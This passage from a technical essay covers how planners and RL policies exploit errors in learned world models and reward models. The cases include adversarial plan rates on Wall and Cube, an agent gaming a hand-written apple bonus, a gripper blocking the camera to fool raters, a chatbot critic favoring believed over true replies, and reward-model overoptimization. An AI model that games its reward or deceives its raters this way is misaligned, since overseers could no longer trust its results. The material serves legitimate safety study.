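Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. Raising the temperature, which adds noise to the imagined game, helped in two ways. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost never samples the Gaussian component in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear whatever the policy does. A higher temperature brings them back. It also makes the model's hidden state harder to control, so exploits that depend on controlling it precisely earn less during training. With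 too much noise, the imagined game becomes too hard to learn from.

The results at the two lowest temperatures are therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than they look. If no monster ever fires, every policy survives in the imagined game, so the model's error helps them all equally and training can't select for policies that exploit it. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case, but Ha and Schmidhuber describe them without saying how often they occurred. The scores also vary a lot from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best setting.

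In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) found that trajectory optimization can exploit a learned model, and described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They trained a network to predict a simulated chemical reactor and used gradients to plan an increase in production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly and broke the 300 kPa pressure limit. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the predicted rewards rose well above the real ones, and the gap was larger with a gradient planner than with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, neither planner exploited the model, which was already very good after a few episodes.

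Such comparisons gave CEM a reputation for being fairly safe. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) still cites CEM's robustness to compounding errors as a reason for choosing it.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested that reputation on world models that other groups had released. In two of their three main tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. In the third, Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. They used DINO-WM for Wall and LeWorldModel for TwoRoom and Cube. DINO-WM predicts the agent's position and the features that a pretrained image network extracts from the camera picture.

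None of these planners has a reward model. Each planner is given an image of the goal, and the *cost* of a plan is the distance between its predicted final latent state and the encoded goal image. The planner therefore looks for a low cost instead of a high reward. CEM runs for 30 iterations, and in each it samples 300 plans and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. A plan has 25 actions, and the world model predicts one latent state for every five actions.

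Tian and colleagues executed the average plan after every iteration, whereas a normal test would execute only the final plan. They started each run from the same state and recorded whether it reached the goal. They also computed a true cost by applying the distance formula used for the predicted cost to the final image of the real run, so any gap between the two costs is dynamics error.

On 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, fell to 0.39 after 30, and was 0.28 when the search ran for 60. If the world model were accurate enough, success would level off instead of falling. The median predicted cost kept falling over the 30 iterations, while the true cost rose after the eleventh. Success declined much less on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, although the predicted cost fell by a factor of at least 30 on all three.

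These averages combine problems that the planner gained with problems that it lost. Tian and colleagues therefore take the problems that the plan solved after at least one iteration and define the *adversarial rate* as the share of them that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems but ended with a failing one for 64 of them, a rate of 52 percent. The failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working one in every problem where they could compare the two, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. These are reversals of the kind the value-inversion theorem describes, and they occur between plans that the planner reached in its own search.

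The adversarial rate does not measure how much success a better stopping point would recover. A problem counts as solved if its plan worked after any one of the 30 iterations, and plans for different problems work at different iterations. On Cube, the adversarial rate is 16 percent, but the final success rate is only 4 percentage points below that of the best single iteration. The adversarial rate also excludes problems the planner never solved, such as the other 26 on Wall.

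### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues repeated the test with a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI. MPPI averages the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower cost, while CEM keeps a fixed number of the best plans. They also added three tasks. In PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, in PointMaze it crosses a maze, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target.

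| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWorldModel | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWorldModel | 16% | 25 of 152 |
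| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWorldModel | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWorldModel | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

In seven combinations, the planner failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems it had previously solved. These seven include all three world models and both planners, so the failure isn't specific to one checkpoint.

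In the other six combinations, the planner lost 43 of 672 problems in total, or about 6 percent. CEM with DINO-WM ended with a success rate of 0.92 on PushT and 1.00 on PointMaze. It lost none of the problems it had solved earlier in the search, even though it scores 9,000 candidate plans per problem at the released settings, which is a fair amount of optimization pressure against a learned network. These two samples are small, though, and a true loss rate of about 1 percent could easily produce no losses. The 6 to 8 percent loss rates in the other four combinations may partly be noise, since a plan that only just reaches the goal can miss it after a small change that has little to do with exploitation.

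The six combinations are evidence against the strong form of the argument, that searching over enough plans always ends in an overrated one. They also show that the planning algorithm alone doesn't determine the loss, since the same world-model design with the same type of planner lost 52 percent on Wall and nothing on PushT or PointMaze. The choice of planner still makes some difference. MPPI lost more than CEM with both world models tested on Wall, but the two did about equally well on Cube and TwoRoom.

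"Seven out of thirteen" is not an estimate of how common the problem is among planners in general, because the thirteen cover only the tasks that happened to come with a few public releases. Four of them are versions of Wall, which account for 189 of the 346 lost problems. On the other nine, the planners lost 14 percent of the problems they had solved, and a large part of that loss was on Reacher.

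### Where the errors came from

Because the rate was highest on Wall, Tian and colleagues looked for the cause there and found a mistake in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded pictures but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned from both, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. The planner therefore chooses actions that are too large, and in the simulator the agent can end up on the wrong side of the wall. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, most of these failures disappeared.

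This resembles the fast-arm example. The error grows with the size of the action, and the search moves toward larger actions because the predicted cost keeps falling in that direction. The model's validation loss was normal, presumably because the held-out recordings contain the same mismatch, so the usual check did not detect the problem. One can read the result as a data bug with little relevance to carefully built models, but data sets for real robots surely contain comparable mistakes.

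In Cube, only 3 percent of the planned actions lay outside the range of the training data, so most of the failing plans combined actions within that range into a sequence that the world model mispredicted. None of the scores that Tian and colleagues computed from the predictions or the actions reliably separated failing plans from working ones.

They also measured how much of the predicted difference between plans was real by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and comparing their predicted and true costs. After 10 iterations, on average 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 iterations, only 44 percent did, and the rest was model error. These percentages are an empirical counterpart of the fraction of an apparent gain that is real in the optimizer's curse. Part of the decline may come from CEM itself,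 because later candidates are more alike and so differ less in true cost.

On Wall the true cost went up, even though a real share of 44 percent would still allow slow progress if errors were independent of true costs. The predicted and true costs must therefore have moved in opposite directions on many problems, which the average share doesn't show. The optimizer's curse alone can't explain this result, because the explanation requires an error that gets worse along the path of the search.

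### Failures with other causes

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this from model error by using problems for which they already knew a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Whenever CEM failed, they computed the predicted cost of this known solution. If it was lower than the predicted cost of every recorded candidate, the search had missed a plan that the model would have ranked first. Otherwise, the model had ranked a failing plan at least as high as a working one.

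On PushT, most failures were of the first type (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM), which fits the low adversarial rates for that task. The results were the opposite on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, where the known solution never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. Jia and colleagues tested whether the goal distance could identify the successful run in a pair where one succeeded and one failed. It was right 94 percent of the time when computed from the real final picture, but only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, when computed from the predicted one. The problem was therefore the world model's predictions rather than the goal distance. Two world models trained on real-robot data also failed mostly through model error in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

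The type of failure can change within one task. When Jia and colleagues placed the PushT goal twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became ranking errors, so a low adversarial rate on short problems is weak evidence about the rate on longer ones.

In 19 of 25 failures on Wall, Jia and colleagues found that the known solution had a lower predicted cost than any candidate in CEM's final round, which makes them search failures. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' result because the two papers make different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compare the failing plan with an earlier working one, while Jia and colleagues compare it with a known solution. CEM can replace a mediocre working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost, and never try an excellent plan whose predicted cost is lower still. The Wall failures therefore probably involve both a model error and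 a search failure.

More search can also be wasted without doing much harm. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a gradient planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Over 720 starting states, the real distance to the current subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps, then stayed almost flat, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap between the two distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

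Liu and colleagues then tested how well the same world model ranked plans in sets of eight. Among action sequences from the training data, it picked the best of the eight 27 percent of the time, about twice the chance rate of 12.5 percent. Among plans that the gradient planner had already optimized, it picked the best 12 percent of the time. Some of this drop is expected, because optimized plans all have low predicted costs and are therefore harder to rank. Although the planner had exploited the model, the optimized plans the model picked still ended closer to the subgoal than the recorded sequences it picked, at 24.3 against 30.1.

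Some planning failures remain even when there is no learned model to exploit. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the world model with the exact simulator on 16 Metaworld tasks and let the planner look five steps ahead. Its success fell from 92 to 41 percent when they moved the target from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was almost the same, at 40 percent. They blame the distance score, which favors states close to the target even when the task requires a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for agents that train a policy inside a model learned from a fixed set of recordings. Several methods designed to guard against errors in the learned dynamics failed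 completely on most environments when given the true dynamics.

So a planner's failure rate on a benchmark does not measure model exploitation. To attribute a failure to the learned dynamics, researchers need at least a comparison with the true dynamics or a working plan that the model ranked too low.

### Unfamiliar actions in MuZero's model

The CEM planners above start from broad random guesses. MuZero's search instead uses a policy network to propose moves, and He and colleagues examined how much the learned model relies on those proposals. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They then took states from the agents' own play and, for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two, compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment would give.

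In all three environments, prediction error was smallest for the sequences the agent was most likely to play and grew steadily for less likely ones. More training made this pattern clearer, possibly because a more settled policy produces less varied data. Even for the agent's own behavior, predictions were very accurate only over short horizons and got worse toward the limit of 5 or 10 steps. Errors on unlikely sequences matter because planning is supposed to find behavior that is better than the current policy, and therefore different from it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later.

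He and colleagues next removed the policy network's influence from the search by making the term $P(s,a)$ in MuZero's selection rule equal for all actions. They also replaced the value function with random rollouts inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

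With the policy network restored, planning in the learned model did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was modest compared with that from planning with the true dynamics. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy network. In these experiments, the network's proposals directed the search toward promising moves and also kept it among familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where guided search followed branches with smaller prediction errors than unguided search did.

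This is good evidence that the model is unreliable for unfamiliar behavior, but only indirect evidence of exploitation. He and colleagues measured the size of the errors without separating overestimates from underestimates. A free search would also fail if the predictions were merely noisy, because it would choose almost at random. Showing that MuZero picks overrated moves would require a test like the one on Wall, which compares the move the search finally prefers with a better one it abandoned.

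Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) come closer to such a test in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, where they vary the number of simulations per move for agents trained with only 16 to 18. More simulations improved play in 9x9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored close to the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once searches ran to thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search in these two games. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause.

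They also suggest why MuZero tolerates an inaccurate model as well as it does. Tree search averages the predicted returns for each action, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In Go, an average over 15 or 30 predicted states had a much smaller error than a single predicted value. CEM benefits less from this effect because it selects plans by their individual scores. However, averaging cannot remove an error that has the same sign in every branch, and in Pong it barely changed the error.

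### Short tasks with known answers

The tasks in these experiments are small. A Wall plan has 25 actions, and the MuZero agents that He and colleagues tested played three simple games. Real robots appear almost only in recorded data. Alrasheed and colleagues tested how well their models rank actions on recordings of a real arm, and found that the models were reliable over distances no longer than in simulation. Nobody has published an adversarial rate for a large world model that plans over hours, and results from small models don't show whether it would be higher or lower. A larger model should make fewer errors on familiar behavior, but a longer plan gives the remaining errors more steps over which to compound.

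In all of these studies, a simulator or game also determined whether the plan had worked. The planners optimized survival time, game points or distance to a goal picture, and none of these scores came from people's judgments of an outcome. Tian and colleagues could attribute the gap on Wall to the dynamics because they could apply the same distance formula to the real final picture. With a reward model trained on human judgments, that comparison would still detect errors in the predicted future, but it would miss a plan whose real outcome the reward model overrates.

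## What changes when the reward is learned from human judgments too?

In an agent that plans toward what people want, the reward model is trained on people's ratings. During planning, it scores only the outcomes that the world model predicts, not the real ones. A predicted image may be unlike any that a person has rated, such as one showing a cup partly merged with the gripper.

### A wrong picture or a wrong score

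Suppose the arm has to pick up the cup, and people have rated thousands of photographs, giving a 1 when the gripper holds the cup and a 0 when it doesn't. The planner considers closing the gripper slightly to the left of the cup, where the fingers would close on air. The world model, trained mostly on successful grasps, predicts a frame with the cup in the gripper, and the reward model gives this frame 0.95. A person would also conclude from the frame that the arm is holding the cup, so the reward model has rated the frame correctly, even though the grasp it shows won't happen.

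A second plan uses the trick from an example that Skalse and colleagues recount. The gripper stops directly between the cup and the camera. The world model predicts this frame correctly, but from this angle the cup appears to be between the fingers, so the reward model again outputs 0.95. A person who noticed the trick, or had a second camera, would give the plan a 0.

| | Wrong picture | Wrong score |
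|---|---|---|
| Predicted frame | Cup in the gripper | Gripper in front of the cup |
| Real outcome | Empty gripper beside the cup | Gripper in front of the cup |
| Predicted reward | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct reward for the predicted frame | 1 | 0 |
| Correct reward for the real outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Reward error | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Dynamics error | 1 | 0 |

Both plans have the same predicted reward, and both leave the cup on the table, but the errors behind them need different fixes. When the world model wrongly predicts a held cup, the fix is to train it on a recording of the failed attempt, from which it can learn that closing the gripper there misses the cup. More ratings won't correct the prediction, because anyone who rates the predicted frame will confirm its high score. Forcing the score down would teach the reward model that a held cup is bad, so it would underrate real grasps.

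That recording doesn't correct the wrong score, because the world model already predicted the frame correctly. The reward model needs a label of 0 from someone who can tell that the cup is not in the gripper. If a single camera view doesn't show whether the cup is in the gripper, more labels won't help until the system has another camera.

Running the reward model on the real final frame tells the two cases apart, as the goal distance did on Wall. The score falls if the world model was at fault and stays high if the reward model was.

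The two kinds of error also interact when a plan leads outside the training data of both networks. Suppose one plan in 100 makes the world model predict a garbled frame, and the reward model overrates one in 10 garbled frames but almost no real photographs. One plan in 1,000 then gets a high score it doesn't deserve, which is as common as the glitch in the earlier example. Testing the reward model on real photographs would reveal almost none of these errors. Treating the two error rates as independent would probably underestimate the risk, because the world model's errors produce the inputs on which the reward model is least reliable.

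### Asking people about imagined behavior

One way to find reward errors early is to search for them and show people the results. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this, ReQueST, which starts with a world model learned from recorded behavior. The algorithm then repeatedly searches for imagined trajectories, has a user label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and retrains the reward model on the labels. Finally, an agent plans with the two models, replanning as it goes.

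The search looks for four types of trajectory:

- those with the highest predicted reward, which may include outcomes that the reward model overrates
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe states
- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- those that differ most from the trajectories the user has already labeled

For each type, the algorithm maximizes $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$. Here $J$ measures how well a trajectory $\tau$ fits the type, $p$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned models, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be.

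In a simple two-dimensional task, the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first reward model had learned from a few demonstrations that moving up and to the right led to the goal, and it wrongly extrapolated high reward to states past the goal. The first reward-maximizing queries therefore landed in the corner beyond the goal. The user labeled them neutral, and later queries were concentrated inside the goal. The final reward model detected every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models learned only from real behavior in the training environment, where the agent rarely came near the trap, failed 75 percent of the time.

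This is a clean demonstration on an easier problem. A program simulated the user and always labeled correctly, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the task's dynamics by hand, so only the reward model could be wrong. Performance on this task didn't suffer when they left out the reward-maximizing queries and kept the other three types, so the result is weak evidence that people need to see those queries.

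In the video game Car Racing, where the world model was learned from images, the search produced uninterpretable trajectories even with a large $\lambda$. Reddy and colleagues then started each trajectory from a real frame and tied it more closely to the world model's predictions. People can only correct the reward model's errors on pictures they understand, so the method may miss some of the worst ones.

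### The same method with real raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with paid contractors. Their agent moved through a simulated arena in first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

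Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena and produced about 10 million frames for the world model. One contractor then spent 10 hours rating short imagined clips by drawing a curve with the mouse. The curve was higher when the agent was near an apple and at its minimum when the agent was near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the other 200, Rahtz and colleagues followed the gradient through the reward model and the world model to find actions with especially high or low predicted reward, and then retrained the reward model.

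The finished agent ate an average of two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random averaged one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A standard agent trained by trial and error on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times while learning. With ReQueST, only the contractors fell off during training, and there were 3 to 20 times fewer falls.

The agent used a weak planner, which drew 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, executed the first half of the best one, and planned again. The gradient search that selected clips for the contractor optimized the predicted reward much harder than the agent did. That difference is a sensible safety margin, but it also means the agent's good behavior is little evidence of how a stronger planner would behave with the same two networks.

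Rahtz and colleagues also investigated the agent's failures. They restarted the world model from the state where the agent had gone wrong, steered it by keyboard, and watched a graph of the predicted reward. Apples appeared and disappeared in the predicted frames, and the predicted reward rose and fell with them. In one case, the agent had considered a plan that led to an apple but turned away because the reward model didn't respond to the apple. The researchers suspect that the world model's poor predicted frames caused most of the reward model's problems, but even with full access to both networks and the simulator, they found it hard to identify the cause and could not rule out inconsistent ratings.

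Most of these mistakes made the agent miss good plans, which is not exploitation. The clearest exploit involved a bonus that Rahtz and colleagues had written by hand. The agent received 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then fell sharply within 15 steps, since this happens when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then turned back to do it again. A nearby apple that vanished only because of a prediction error would also trigger the bonus.

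The contractors had rules for bad pictures too. They were to draw a 0 when a clip was too blurry to understand, and to ignore an apple that was only partly visible. These ratings are conventions, but they can affect which plan a planner chooses. Since the edge of the arena got the lowest possible rating, a plan whose prediction becomes blurry can score higher than one whose prediction clearly shows the edge.

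### Robot policies trained inside video models

In 2026, researchers combined learned world models and learned reward models mainly to train robot policies that act without search. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The policy acts inside a video-generating world model with about five billion parameters, and a separate reward model predicts from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task. GRPO, a policy gradient method, then compares a group of imagined attempts and makes the actions from the better ones more likely.

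Jiang and colleagues give a real example of the wrong-picture case. Their world model predicts a video of a successful grasp, but the real robot misses the object. They call such mismatches *hallucinations* and warn that training will reward the policy for exploiting them. To limit this, they start some of the imagined attempts from recorded frames close to the critical moment, so the world model has fewer steps in which to drift. They also pause once to collect new recordings with the improved policy and use these to update the world model.

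On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a starting policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. WoVR raised this to 69.5 percent. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these precautions, reached 50.9 percent. On a real Franka arm, success rose from 51.1 percent to 64.5 percent with WMPO and 80.0 percent with WoVR. The two methods also use different world models, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the precautions alone. WMPO still improved the average and lowered success on none of the four LIBERO suites, which suggests that exploitation doesn't always ruin training against two learned networks. It gained nothing on the suite with the longest tasks, which fits the idea that errors build up over longer predictions.

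### Discounting hallucinated rollouts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, extend WoVR with a third network that estimates how unreliable each predicted clip is. They trained it by comparing predicted clips with the real recordings of the same actions. It outputs a score $H$ between 0 and 1, and training uses the reduced reward

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the reward model's output and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount.

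The detector seems to work fairly well. In a test on 50 clips, 18 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated, it ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one about 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A sharp, realistic frame therefore doesn't indicate that the prediction is right, and a reward model or a person who sees only that frame is unlikely to detect the error.

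The effect on the policy was smaller and less consistent. Chen and colleagues trained with and without the discount for 200 steps, with $\alpha=0.3$ and the world model fixed throughout:

| LIBERO suite | Success without discount | Success with discount | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% | +8.0 |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% | +2.6 |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% | −2.4 |

On Object, the discounted version was also slightly behind after 120 steps. On Goal, a stronger discount of $\alpha=1$ raised success to 66.2 percent, but a designer would have to know in advance which strength suits which tasks. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the paper's version of WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. The three-trial lead over WoVR could easily be due to chance.

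The formula may explain part of the mixed result. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's spread. Suppose that one of eight imagined attempts is a completely hallucinated success with $H=1$, and the other seven fail. With $\alpha=0.3$, the hallucinated success gets a reward of 0.7 and the failures get 0. Dividing by the spread cancels the factor of 0.7, so the update reinforces the hallucinated attempt as much as it would a real success. The discount only has an effect when the group also contains a more reliable success. If one of the seven failures is replaced by a success with $H=0$, that attempt gets a weight of 1.96 and the hallucinated one gets 1.21, whereas both would get 1.62 without the discount. The discount therefore reduces how much the update reinforces the hallucinated attempt, but the attempt still becomes more likely.

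*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to WoVR, is designed to keep hallucinations from building up. It divides a long task into stages, begins imagined attempts at the start of each stage, and gives each stage its own reward. It also smooths the random variation in the policy's actions, because jittery movements made the world model's predictions worse. On a real four-stage task in which a robot packages a phone, success rose from 30 to 75 percent.

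### How much of this evidence is direct?

The reward models in these robot experiments predict whether a task is complete, which a simulator or an observer can check fairly easily, rather than what people prefer. GRPO also trains a policy instead of searching for a plan. Zhou and colleagues mention a system closer to a planner, WEAVER, which predicts rewards along with future states and uses them to plan at test time. Jiang and colleagues describe other work that constructs preferences from a world model's predicted outcomes. If the world model hallucinates a success, it could produce a wrong preference that no person has judged.

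The experiment by Rahtz and colleagues comes closest to the full combination of ratings from real people, a learned world model and a planner that uses both. It covered one family of tasks in one simulated arena, the planner compared 128 random plans, and one contractor supplied the ratings for each round. Rahtz and colleagues did not measure how often the planner rejected a sound plan in favor of an overrated one, which Tian and colleagues measured for goal pictures. There is therefore very little direct evidence about strong planners that optimize a reward learned from human preferences. Most expectations about them rest on theory and on experiments with either a learned reward or a learned world model, but not both.

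### Correcting the reward after the plan

MuZero has an advantage here because it trains on the rewards that the environment returns. If the search picks a move because the network overrated it, the environment returns the correct reward for that outcome. The planner's mistakes thus produce the data that corrects them, but only after it has made some bad moves. Those do little harm in an Atari game, though a robot might break the cup before the error is corrected.

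A reward model trained on human judgments gets no such number. People have to review the outcomes, and they can't review them all. If they review one outcome in 100 at random, an agent can repeat an overrated plan 50 times and there is still a 61 percent chance that nobody has reviewed it. Reviewing the plans with the highest predicted rewards first would help a lot, which is the reasoning behind ReQueST's reward-maximizing queries.

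The raters also have to judge correctly. Suppose placing the gripper in front of the cup fools 80 percent of raters into thinking the robot has grasped it. The true reward is 0, but a reward model that minimizes squared error will learn to predict 0.8, and more ratings of the same kind will only bring it closer to 0.8. If a real attempt to grasp the cup works 70 percent of the time and raters always recognize the result, its expected reward is 0.7, so the planner will choose the trick. The reward model predicts the ratings accurately, but the ratings are wrong, so a test on new ratings from the same people would not detect the error.

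The essay *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* applies the same reasoning to an imagined chatbot that plans its replies with a world model of the user and a critic trained on the user's feedback. The critic could learn to favor replies that are true or replies that the user believes. Both rules usually predict good feedback, but the second also predicts it when the user is mistaken, so training favors the second. The strength of this thought experiment depends on how often people are wrong in ways that a network can predict, and on whether the critic could learn both rules about equally easily.

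Giving raters better information, as the second camera does, can reduce such mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues say their method works only if people can recognize unsafe states. They consider this assumption reasonable for present tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognize. The essay adds the caveat that its imagined critic learns from scratch, whereas current language models start from human text, which probably contributes a good deal to their mostly decent behavior.

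## How does this differ from fine-tuning a pretrained language model?

Chatbots also learn from reward models trained on human judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a language model that has learned to predict human-written text. They have it answer prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and use a policy gradient method to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model surely overrates some texts, just as a planner's evaluator overrates some plans, but chatbots trained this way mostly write sensible answers. This may be partly because a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original model.

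### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Call the starting model the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt, let $y$ be a complete answer and $r(y)$ its predicted reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

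The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, includes the short proof. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. So the ideal result of RLHF is a reweighted version of the original model, whereas a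 planner simply returns the top-scoring plan.

For two answers, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

An answer that the reference policy makes a billion times less likely than an ordinary one therefore needs a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 10^9$, or about $20.7\beta$, to become equally likely:

| How much less likely under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
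|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| A million times | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| A billion times | 20.7 | 2.1 | 0.21 |

If rewards for ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1, an advantage of 20.7 is too large for a strange answer to reach, but 2.1 is achievable, since a good ordinary answer might have that much. So whether the penalty keeps out strange answers depends mostly on $\beta$.

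A factor of a billion can also come from small differences in the probabilities of individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models write in. A 100-token answer is about a billion times less likely than an ordinary answer if each of its tokens is about 19 percent less likely than its counterpart. And there may be many overrated answers. If there are a million, each a billion times less likely than one ordinary answer, each needs an advantage of only $6.9\beta$ for their combined probability to match that of the ordinary answer.

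A penalty strong enough to contain a large error also removes most of the benefit of optimizing, as the earlier glitch example illustrates. One plan in 1,000 had a glitch that added 20 points to its score and made it 5 points worse in reality. If a policy follows the formula for $\pi^*$ with random plans as the reference, it picks a glitched plan almost every time at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=5$ it does so 5 percent of the time, which still makes it slightly worse than picking at random. At $\beta=10$ the share falls to 0.7 percent, and the average true value is 0.06 points above random. Without glitches, the policy could have used $\beta=1$ and gained one point.

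### How text generation differs from planning

A language model generating text has exact dynamics. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the process formally. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward depends only on the finished text. The dynamics error from the earlier decomposition is therefore zero, and the reward model scores the actual answer rather than a prediction of it, though the score can still be wrong, as in the example of the gripper in front of the cup. The dynamics are no longer exact when the model searches the web or runs code, because the result comes from outside, but developers can run the real tool during training and score the actual result.

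Policy gradients directly reinforce only the answers that the policy sampled. An answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a million samples. A gradient-based planner doesn't rely on chance sampling, because it follows the evaluator's gradient toward untried inputs. Kwa and colleagues ran a comparable search on a language reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Their method, an accelerated version of an attack that finds adversarial prompts, swapped tokens over 1,000 iterations to raise the predicted reward. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chat model Llama 2, or about −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that wrote this text 1 percent of the time would incur a penalty for 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. RLHF would almost certainly never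 have sampled the text, and its training objective would have done little to favor it.

Sampling limits how much each update can change the policy, but not how much a long series of updates can. If the reward model favors long answers, training makes somewhat longer answers common, the policy then samples even longer ones, and so on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that its authors had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

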